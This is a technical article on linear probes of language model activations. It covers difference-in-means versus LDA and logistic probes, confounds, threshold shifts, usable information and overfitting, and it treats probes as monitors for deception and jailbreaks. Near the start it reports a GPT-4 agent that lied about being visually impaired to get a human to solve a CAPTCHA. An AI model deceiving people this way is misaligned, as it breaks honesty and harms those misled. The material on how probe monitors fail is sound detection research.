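# Linear probes as classifiers of model internals: what difference-in-means probes capture and where probes overfit

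## What a linear probe is and how it is trained

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as its input. A language model computes many thousands of numbers while it processes a sentence, and a probe uses some of them to classify the sentence, for example as true or false, or as harmful or harmless. Training the probe does not change the network. It fits only the probe's weights, one for each input number, and a constant.

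AI safety researchers became interested in probes partly because a model's output can mislead. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented by OpenAI in which a GPT-4 agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps bots off websites) by claiming to be a visually impaired human. If activations differ between statements the model treats as true and statements it treats as false, a classifier trained on the activations might detect deception that isn't apparent from the text. It would also take little extra computation, since the model already computes the activations and the probe adds a single weighted sum. How well this works depends a good deal on the training texts and the method used to choose the weights.

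### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates from the current vector and adds them back:

$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

Here $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is a small network that processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues developed this description in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes on that paper, gives the equations in short form.

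An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token, and its length is the dimension $d$. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers and $d$ = 4,096, and the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers and $d$ = 16,384. So a sentence of 20 tokens gives the smaller model 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. A linear probe usually takes just one of those 640 vectors, $x$, and computes the score

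$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

The vector $w$ is the probe's direction. A high score means that the activation lies far along it.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers usually train the probe on the last token's vector. Each token's vector can draw only on the text up to that token, so only the last one can draw on the whole text.

Marks and Tegmark tested this choice on LLaMA-2 models. They used two prompts that differed only in one city name, which made the final statement true in one ("Toronto is in Canada") and false in the other ("Chicago is in Canada"). They copied activations from the true prompt into the model's run on the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". As expected, copying had an effect at the city name and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. It also had an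 effect at the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the full stop. At the last word, the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" together whether true or false.

Another option is pooling, which combines the activations of many tokens by taking their average or maximum. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling with using only the last token, for a probe that detects whether a case breaks a written regulation. The last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The maximum over tokens gave 0.885, and the average over all tokens gave 0.853. That ranking holds for short texts that end on the facts of the case. When the same text ended on the rule instead, the last-token probe dropped to 0.668, and it did no better than chance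 on a benchmark whose cases were mostly too long for the probe's input window.

Most researchers choose the layer by trying them all and keeping the one that does best on held-out labelled data. This can make a probe look better than it is. Sadhu and colleagues put a random direction through their procedure, which picks the best of 17 layers, and it scored 0.71 on average on the test data. Their probe's score of 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.71, because comparing it with 0.5 overrates the probe.

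### The labelled texts

Training starts with texts from both classes, such as a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones. The researcher runs the model on each text and stores the activation at the chosen layer and token.

The texts will differ in more than their labels. A *nuisance feature* is a property that varies in the activations independently of the label. For example, some statements may concern European cities and others Asian ones, with the same proportion of true statements in each group. A *confound* is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Confounds are more dangerous than nuisance features because a probe can rely on one and still appear very accurate.

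Text probability is an example of a confound. In a dataset of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a statement and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns it. When "not" was inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned to detect probability instead of truth would do well on the original statements but tend to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

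One defence is to train on *contrast pairs*, two inputs that are identical except for the property to be detected. Real pairs only approximate this. The Toronto and Chicago statements, for example, differ in city as well as truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, without labels for which is true, and looks for a direction along which the two activations lie far apart.

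### Three recipes for the direction

The $n$ stored activations are $x_i$, with labels $y_i$ (+1 or −1), and the mean activations of the two classes are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates of the activations vary together around the mean of their class.

| Recipe | Direction $w$ | What one has to estimate or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | the $w$ that, with $b$, minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $d$ weights and a constant; the strength $\lambda$ |
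| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ | two means and a $d \times d$ matrix |
| Difference in means | $\mu_+-\mu_-$ | two means |

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, and fits weights that make the observed labels likely. The sum in the table is the classification loss, which is small when positive examples have high scores and negative examples have low ones. The second term is the *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A weakly regularised probe has $\lambda$ near zero, so the penalty does little to limit how closely the weights fit the training labels.

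A difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, takes its direction by subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's, so it needs no iterative optimization. LDA multiplies the same vector by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which reduces the weight on directions with high within-class variance. Marks and Tegmark apply this correction only when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data. At $d$ = 4,096 it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. The standard fix is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. If $\Sigma$ is itself a multiple of the identity, LDA and difference in means give the same direction.

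With data from one source, the training methods can perform very similarly. Sadhu and colleagues compared them using 2 to 200 training pairs. They had expected difference in means to win when pairs were scarce, but regularised logistic regression tied or beat it at every size, though the average gap at ten pairs was only 0.003 AUROC. Shrinkage LDA brought no benefit and performed very badly with two pairs.

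Linear probes are often compared with two more complex tools. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer between the activation and the score, so it can draw curved boundaries between the classes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers can then train a probe on the strengths of those directions instead of on the raw activation.

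### Scores and thresholds

A probe classifies an activation by comparing its score with a threshold. For a difference-in-means probe, the obvious threshold is halfway between the mean scores of the two classes, so that each activation is assigned to the class whose mean score is nearer. A more careful procedure uses fresh data for each decision. Sadhu and colleagues fitted the direction on 40% of their pairs, chose the layer on another 20% and the threshold on a further 20%, and used the last 20% only once, for the test.

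*Accuracy* is the share of a probe's classifications that are correct. It depends on the threshold and can be misleadingly high when positive examples are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and it doesn't require a threshold.

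Suppose a truth probe with a threshold of 0 scores four true and four false statements from a familiar source, then eight statements from a new one.

| | True statements | False statements | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.5, −0.4, −1.0, −1.6 | 15/16 | 7/8 |
| New source | 4.1, 3.4, 2.9, 2.3 | 2.5, 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 | 15/16 | 4/8 |

In both rows, the true statement scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible true-false pairs. But the probe classifies every statement from the new source as true, because all the scores have risen by 2. This preserves their order but puts them all above the threshold. Such a shift can easily happen if the new source's format or topic adds a constant vector $c$ to every activation, because every score then changes by $w \cdot c$.

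Real probes show the same pattern. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 regulatory domains and tested them on the other 19. Mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of compliant cases in its own domain wrongly flagged a median of 7% in other domains, and 26 to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

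A probe's scores can also be too low, which leads to missed cases. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. Lowering the threshold on the predicted probability from the default of 0.5 to 0.01, the best value, raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848. F1 combines the share of malicious prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probes mostly underestimated how much was at stake in a conversation, compared with GPT-4o's judgement. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), tests ranking and threshold separately. It sets the threshold on one collection of harmless prompts and counts the false alarms on another.

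### Measuring and detecting

The mathematics is much older than these neural networks. Ronald Fisher introduced his linear discriminant in 1936 to tell iris species apart by their flower measurements. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the use of such classifiers on learned representations of language to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the name "probes" to image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at every layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, their probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, making its readings meaningless. By 2023, several groups had trained probes on language models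 to separate true statements from false ones.

Alain and Bengio wanted to measure what a network represents, but a probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret as such a measurement. Some of the accuracy may come from the probe itself. Belinkov describes a control for this by Hewitt and Liang, which gives words random labels, retrains the probe, and checks how much of its accuracy remains. Linear probes tended to lose far more accuracy than non-linear ones, which is desirable because random labels can only be memorised. High accuracy may not come from the network's training either. In a small digit-recognition network that Alain and Bengio had not yet trained, the random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

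A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the property. *Probes*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from CS 221M, gives the example of a professor whose students do better in the final if they hand in more assignments and get higher grades. A logistic regression that separates students who pass from those who fail might still put a negative weight on the number of assignments, and it would be a mistake to conclude that students should hand in fewer.

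The other use of a probe is to detect things like harmful requests or lies, and here it matters much less whether the model relies on the direction. The probe has to classify unlabelled inputs correctly at a threshold fixed in advance. Confounds are a problem for this use too. Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe, which had an AUROC of 0.952, is meant to classify cases against a written rule. When they deleted the rule from the text, the probe's performance did not drop significantly in any of the 20 domains.

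## What a difference in means captures, in theory

A probe can perform poorly for two reasons. The activations may not separate the classes in a way that a linear classifier could use, or they may do so but the method for choosing the probe's direction may miss part of that separation. The difference-in-means direction is zero exactly when there is no separation a linear classifier could use, but when there is some, the probe can still miss most of it.

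### Information that a linear classifier can use

The usual measure of how much an activation $X$ reveals about a label $Y$ is their mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. It is the number of bits of uncertainty about $Y$ that $X$ removes for an observer with unlimited computing power. Processing can destroy mutual information but never add to it, so by this measure no layer of a network improves on the raw text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this property to object to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If a model never gives two different sentences the same vectors, then in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Their example was BERT, an early language model from Google, but the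 argument applies to any network.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with one who must pick a predictor from a fixed family $\mathcal{V}$. Their definitions are

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

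where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the label $y$ after seeing $x$, and $\varnothing$ stands for no input. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is just mutual information. If it contains only the functions $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$, the result is the *linearly available information*: the number of bits that the best linear classifier, with unlimited training data, saves over the best constant guess.

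Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are of little use until decrypted. Decryption doesn't increase the mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that computed features only make existing information easier to use. A layer of a language model can likewise make information easier for a linear probe to use.

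The choice of measure affects which probe to train. Pimentel and colleagues recommended the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. They granted that simple probes might instead measure "ease of extraction", but said this still lacked a rigorous definition, except possibly in the work of Xu and colleagues. The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues showed the need for such a definition. In six of eleven languages, they estimated that BERT's vectors contain less information about parts of speech than a table of fixed word vectors. BERT's vectors cannot actually contain less, and the paper attributed the result to the difficulty of fitting complex probes on limited data. Linearly available information is easier to estimate. For one linear family with bounded weights and inputs, Xu and colleagues proved that the error shrinks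 in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

### The equal-means theorem

Comparing the classes' mean activations shows whether any information is linearly available. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that the means are equal if and only if no linear predictor $w \cdot x + b$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss. Convex losses, whose graphs never curve downwards as the score changes, include the logistic loss and squared error.

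When the two classes have equal means, no linear predictor has a lower average convex loss than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. The average scores are $w\cdot\mu_+ + b$ and $w\cdot\mu_- + b$, which are the same number when the means are equal, so guessing that number for every input does at least as well as the predictor.

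For the converse, take the logistic loss and let $p$ be the share of positive examples. The best constant guess has $w = 0$ and $b = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At that point the gradient of the expected loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

When a linear classifier starts out making the same prediction for every input, its loss falls fastest along the difference in means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Unless the means are equal, a small step in this direction lowers the loss, so some linear classifier does better than the constant prediction.

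The difference in means also constrains every other useful direction. In a post on difference in means, EleutherAI, one of the research organisations behind *LEACE*, proved that any linear predictor that beats a constant has $w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-) > 0$, so its direction is less than 90 degrees from the difference in means. Conversely, any direction within 90 degrees beats a constant with a suitable scale and offset. This is a weak condition, since half of all directions meet it, but it matters to researchers who try to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Adding a positive multiple of the difference in means raises the score of *every* linear predictor that beats a constant, and no other direction is guaranteed to do this. It therefore pushes in the right direction even if the model's own concept matches the researcher's labels only loosely, though the effect may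 be very small. This guarantee applies to edits, and EleutherAI left open why difference-in-means probes had also seemed to classify well on new kinds of data.

Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to develop LEACE, a method that deletes a concept from activations by equalising the class means while changing the activations as little as possible. They used it to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

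Iterative nullspace projection, a method older than LEACE, trains a linear classifier, deletes the classifier's direction and repeats. On a task with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a new classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Deleting a trained classifier's direction usually leaves differences between the class means, which the next classifier can use.

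### What equal means can hide

If the two classes have equal means, the activations contain no linear information about the label, but they may still encode it in another form. Take statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". Let $a = +1$ if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, and let $b = +1$ for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". A statement is true exactly when $ab = +1$. Suppose an early layer stores only the pair $(a, b)$.

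| Statement | $(a, b)$ | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | true |
| Paris is not in Japan | (−1, −1) | true |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, 1) | false |
| Paris is not in France | (1, −1) | false |

If all four kinds are equally common, both class means are $(0,0)$. This is the XOR pattern, in which the label depends on whether two features agree. The mutual information is one bit, because $(a,b)$ determines whether the statement is true, but the linearly available information is zero. If a later layer computes the product $ab$ and stores it as a third number, the linearly available information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

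The result also depends on which statements the dataset mixes together. For plain statements, the class means are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. As a truth probe, $a$ classifies every plain statement correctly but misclassifies every negated one. The same problem arises in concept erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes equal means over a whole dataset from the stricter requirement of equal means within each subgroup.

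The theorem doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC, because they are not convex losses. In the table above, a classifier that labels a statement true only if $a + b > 1$ gets three of the four kinds right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC. Suppose every negative example scores 0, three quarters of the positive examples score 1, and the rest score −3. Both classes average 0, but a random positive example outranks a random negative one 75% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this score, because with equal means and unlimited data its best weights are all zero. So even when there is "no linear information" in the theorem's sense, a linear rule can still be more than 50% accurate.

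### The best direction and the feature's own direction

If the means do differ, the difference in means will detect it, but it may not be the best direction for classifying. Write $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, and suppose that the two classes are equally common and follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$. A probe with direction $w$ and a threshold halfway between the class means then has accuracy

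$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The numerator grows with the gap between the average scores and the denominator with their spread. The LDA direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, gives the largest value.

Marks and Tegmark explain this geometrically. Multiplying every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns the two classes into round clouds of the same size. The best direction for separating them runs straight from one centre to the other, which is the difference in means in the new coordinates. Converted back to the original coordinates, it is the LDA direction. They also proved that under these assumptions logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction. The difference in means in the original coordinates, $\delta$, matches it only if $\Sigma$ leaves $\delta$'s direction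 unchanged.

Marks and Tegmark nevertheless had a reason to prefer the difference in means. Suppose that the model represents truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and some unrelated feature along $\theta_f$, and that the two directions are not perpendicular:

$$x = y\,\theta_t + z\,\theta_f + \text{noise}.$$

Here $y = \pm1$ is the label and $z$ is the strength of the other feature. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

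$$\delta = 2\theta_t + \Delta\,\theta_f,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the average values of $z$ in the two classes. If $z$ is a nuisance feature, uncorrelated with the label, then $\Delta = 0$ and the difference in means points exactly along $\theta_t$. LDA and logistic regression tilt away from $\theta_t$ in order to cancel the variation along $\theta_f$. They classify better as a result, but their direction is no longer the truth direction.

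If $z$ is a confound, $\Delta$ is not zero and the difference in means includes $\theta_f$ scaled by $\Delta$. With many features, each one contributes its direction times its own $\Delta$. Contrast pairs remove any feature that the two members of a pair share, because its $\Delta$ is exactly zero. Mixing statements with their negations works similarly. The association between city and country, $a$ in the table above, correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones, so it cancels out of $\delta$ in a balanced mixture.

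### A worked example

Let $\theta_t = (1, 0)$ and $\theta_f = (0.6, 0.8)$. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, $z$ has mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 0.25 in each coordinate. Both $z$ and the noise are Gaussian. The within-class covariance is

$$\Sigma = 4\,\theta_f\theta_f^\top + 0.25\,I = \begin{pmatrix}1.69 & 1.92\\ 1.92 & 2.81\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference in means is $(2, 0)$, so that probe uses only the first coordinate, whose average is $y$ and whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.69} = 1.3$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1/1.3)$, about 78%. The LDA direction is proportional to $(2.81, -1.92)$, and its accuracy is $\Phi(1.63)$, about 95%. The activation contains about 0.81 bits of usable information for a linear classifier, out of a possible 1, while the difference-in-means score contains only about 0.33 bits.

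This result is consistent with the equal-means theorem. Deleting the first coordinate would make the class means equal, so all the linear information about the label must depend on that coordinate. The second coordinate carries no information about the label on its own, but it does reveal $z$. LDA in effect uses it to estimate how much $z$ has distorted the first coordinate and subtracts that amount, which improves accuracy by 17 points. The LDA direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta_f$, so $z$ barely changes the LDA score.

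The correction depends on the nuisance feature keeping its direction. Suppose that in new data $\theta_f$ becomes $(0.6, -0.8)$. The difference in means still scores 78%, since the first coordinate hasn't changed, but LDA's accuracy drops to 66% because it now adds the distortion it used to subtract. The difference in means isn't stable under every change, though. If $\theta_f$ had become $(1, 0)$ instead, both probes would have scored between 68% and 69%.

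In the next example, $\theta_f$ is the original one again, but $z$ is a confound. In training, $z$ has mean $y$ and still has variance 4 around that mean, so it tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. At test time the relationship reverses and its mean is $-y$. The difference in means is now proportional to $(1.6, 0.8)$, an equal blend of $\theta_t$ and $\theta_f$. Its accuracy is 83% on data like the training set and exactly 50% after the reversal, while LDA's accuracy falls from 96% to 91%.

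| Training data | Test data | Difference in means | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ unrelated to the label | same as training | 78% | 95% |
| $z$ unrelated to the label | $\theta_f$ becomes (0.6, −0.8) | 78% | 66% |
| $z$ has mean $y$ | same as training | 83% | 96% |
| $z$ has mean $y$ | $z$ has mean $-y$ | 50% | 91% |

So neither recipe is always more robust. In the last row, LDA gives little weight to $\theta_f$ because $z$ varies a lot within each class, but LDA can give a large weight to a confound that varies very little. For example, suppose truth occupies the first coordinate with mean $y$ and variance 1, and a confound occupies the second with mean $0.5y$ and variance 0.04. LDA gives the confound 12.5 times the weight of truth and scores above 99% in training. If the confound reverses, LDA's accuracy falls to about 3%. The difference in means, which weights the two coordinates 1 to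 0.5, falls from 89% to 77%.

These figures assume unlimited training data. With a finite sample, $\Delta$ is generally nonzero even for a pure nuisance feature. In the original example, with 100 statements per class, the nuisance feature's $\Delta$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with a coefficient of 2 for truth. The estimated direction would therefore be slightly off.

### Do real activations look like this?

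*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained difference-in-means, LDA and logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell whether the model had followed the user's instruction or the system's. All three separated the two outcomes cleanly. But the largest remaining source of variation wasn't perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, so it partly affected that probe's score, which didn't happen with LDA or logistic regression. This is what one would expect if the activations contain a strong nuisance feature that isn't perpendicular to $\delta$.

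The assumption of equal covariance also has some support. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared activations for factual and hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The covariance matrices of the two classes had nearly identical eigenvalues, and the paper concludes that the signal lies in the means. That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence allows, because eigenvalues measure how much each class varies along its main axes but not where those axes point, so the covariances could still differ. The paper also compared the directions of the shift and found an average cosine similarity of 0.85 between halves of TruthfulQA with no categories in common, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Between datasets it was 0.12. A mean shift can evidently describe each dataset well and still differ greatly between datasets,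 as it would if each had its own confounds.

A probe's accuracy on familiar data gives little indication of whether it relies on an irrelevant feature. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) trained logistic regression probes on data in which an irrelevant feature was associated with the label to a controlled degree. On CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, increasing that association from 0.5 to 0.9 raised one probe's sensitivity to the irrelevant feature from 0.13 to 0.83. Erasing the feature before training reduced that sensitivity to 0.34 but changed how well the probe recovered the label by less than 0.01.

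### Logistic regression with a strong penalty

Logistic regression and the difference in means may look like rival methods, but the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, connects them. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i r_i\,y_i\,x_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{y_i s(x_i)}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the *wrong* label for example $i$. It is near 0 when the probe is confident and correct, and near 1 when it is confident and wrong. The gradient with respect to $b$ is also zero, so the $r_i$ of the positive examples have the same sum as those of the negative examples. For any $\lambda > 0$, the logistic regression direction is therefore also a difference between two means, but each mean is weighted so that the examples with the largest $r_i$ count the most.

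As $\lambda$ grows, the weighting evens out. Setting $w$ and $b$ to zero would give a loss of $\log 2$, so the best solution must satisfy $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \le \log 2$, and $w$ shrinks towards zero. With balanced classes $b$ goes to zero as well. All the scores approach 0, every $r_i$ approaches ½, and

$$w \approx \frac{1}{4\lambda n}\sum_i y_i x_i = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{8\lambda}.$$

As the penalty grows, the weights shrink toward zero and their direction approaches the difference in means, $\delta$. A strong penalty keeps the classifier close to the constant guess, and from there the loss falls fastest along $\delta$. This is the same gradient as in the equal-means theorem.

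The classes don't have to be balanced as long as the penalty doesn't apply to $b$. If a share $p$ of the examples is positive, $b$ tends to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the limit is $p(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-)/2\lambda$, which still has the same direction as $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Some software penalises $b$ too, and the limit is then proportional to $p\mu_+ - (1-p)\mu_-$. This can point in a quite different direction if the classes are unbalanced and the activations are far from zero on average. The strength of a given penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by 10 requires a $\lambda$ 100 times as large for the same effect.

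Other classifiers behave similarly. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between two classes and has a parameter $C$ that works as the inverse of a penalty. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) shows that with balanced classes, its direction is exactly the difference in means once $C$ falls below some threshold, not just in the limit as $C$ goes to zero.

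In the worked example, with unlimited data, raising $\lambda$ from near zero to a very large value would turn the logistic probe 34 degrees, from the LDA direction to the difference in means, and cut its accuracy from 95% to 78%. A strong penalty can help when data are limited, because a flexible fit adapts to accidents of the sample. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recounts an earlier finding that, for two balanced Gaussian clouds and squared or hinge loss (the loss of a support vector machine), the best penalty was infinite at every ratio of examples to dimensions. This makes sense if the clouds are round, because the difference in means is then the ideal direction and a weaker penalty can only add error.

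*Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) derives an upper bound on the error for data whose variance is spread over many directions, even if not equally. The bound falls steadily as the penalty grows, and the simple average of $y_i x_i$ does better than both moderately penalised and unpenalised fits. The worked example does not meet the condition on variance, because one direction holds nearly all of it. The right penalty for a given probe therefore depends on how much of the variance comes from a few nuisance features, and on whether there are enough examples to learn to cancel them. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for training logistic probes, tunes the penalty strength $\lambda$ for this reason. As $\lambda$ approaches zero on linearly separable data, the weights $r_i$ concentrate on the few examples nearest the boundary, and the direction comes to depend only on those examples.

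## Why a weakly regularised probe fits any training set

Training data are linearly separable if some hyperplane (a flat boundary) has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, such a hyperplane nearly always exists, even if the labels are random. A probe with no regularisation penalty can then reach 100% training accuracy whether or not the activations contain any information about the label.

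### Counting the labellings

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. Suppose that $n$ points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. Of the $2^n$ ways to label them, a linear probe can reproduce

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

When $n$ is at most $d+1$, this sum equals $2^n$, so every labelling is separable. For example, a line can produce all eight labellings of three points in a plane, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot produce are the XOR patterns.

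A probe fits the labels exactly if $w\cdot x_i + b = y_i$ for each of the $n$ examples. This gives $n$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns, which have a solution for any labels if the points are in general position and $n \le d+1$. With 400 such examples in about 5,000 dimensions, there are about 4,600 more unknowns than equations, so each of the $2^{400}$ (roughly $10^{120}$) possible labellings has a probe that fits it perfectly. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the correct labels from any others.

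Collecting a few thousand more examples doesn't necessarily help. Exactly half of all labellings are separable when $n = 2(d+1)$, which is 8,194 examples for $d$ = 4,096. The share drops sharply around that point, from 98.5% with 8,000 examples to about 1% with 8,400, according to an approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a note on the NYU website.

Real activations aren't always in general position. At the model's input, for example, a full stop usually has the same vector in every statement, so no probe can separate anything there. But training sets are often separable in practice. *RAPTOR* fitted almost unpenalised linear classifiers to the training data at 28 layers for each of six datasets, and they made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. Some of the other 16 may be separable too, because the optimizer sometimes stopped before converging. These were real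 labels, so some of the separability probably reflects real information.

### Logistic regression without a penalty

Once a probe separates its training data, scaling up its weights and bias always lowers its loss. An example with a score of 2 on the correct side has a logistic loss of 0.127. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles the score and cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0003. Neither change moves the boundary between the classes. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no set of weights minimises it.

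Although the weights grow forever, their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are approximately $\hat w \log t$, where

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. (The proof leaves out the constant $b$, which one can treat as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.) The reason is that $r_i$, the probability of the wrong label, sets how much each example pulls on the direction. For a confidently correct example, $r_i$ is roughly $e^{-y_i s(x_i)}$. If two examples score 10 and 15 on the correct side, the nearer one pulls about 150 times as hard.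 When the weights have doubled and the scores are 20 and 30, it pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, matter.

The probe's direction converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. For almost every dataset the error shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. A probe trained without a penalty therefore depends on when the researcher stopped the optimizer. It also depends on the choice of optimizer, since Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different direction. A tiny penalty removes this ambiguity. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rosset and others that the penalised solution also tends to the maximum-margin direction as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

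In very high dimensions, this direction can depend on nearly every training example, not just the handful of support vectors commonly said to fix it. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) describes an earlier finding that for isotropic Gaussian data, which vary equally in all directions, every training example is likely to be a support vector once $d$ is around $n\log n$. For 400 examples, $n\log n$ is about 2,400, so at $d = 4{,}096$ nearly all of them would be support vectors. When every example is a support vector, the maximum-margin separator is the smallest $w$ that solves $w\cdot x_i = y_i$, a link that Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) explore in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*.

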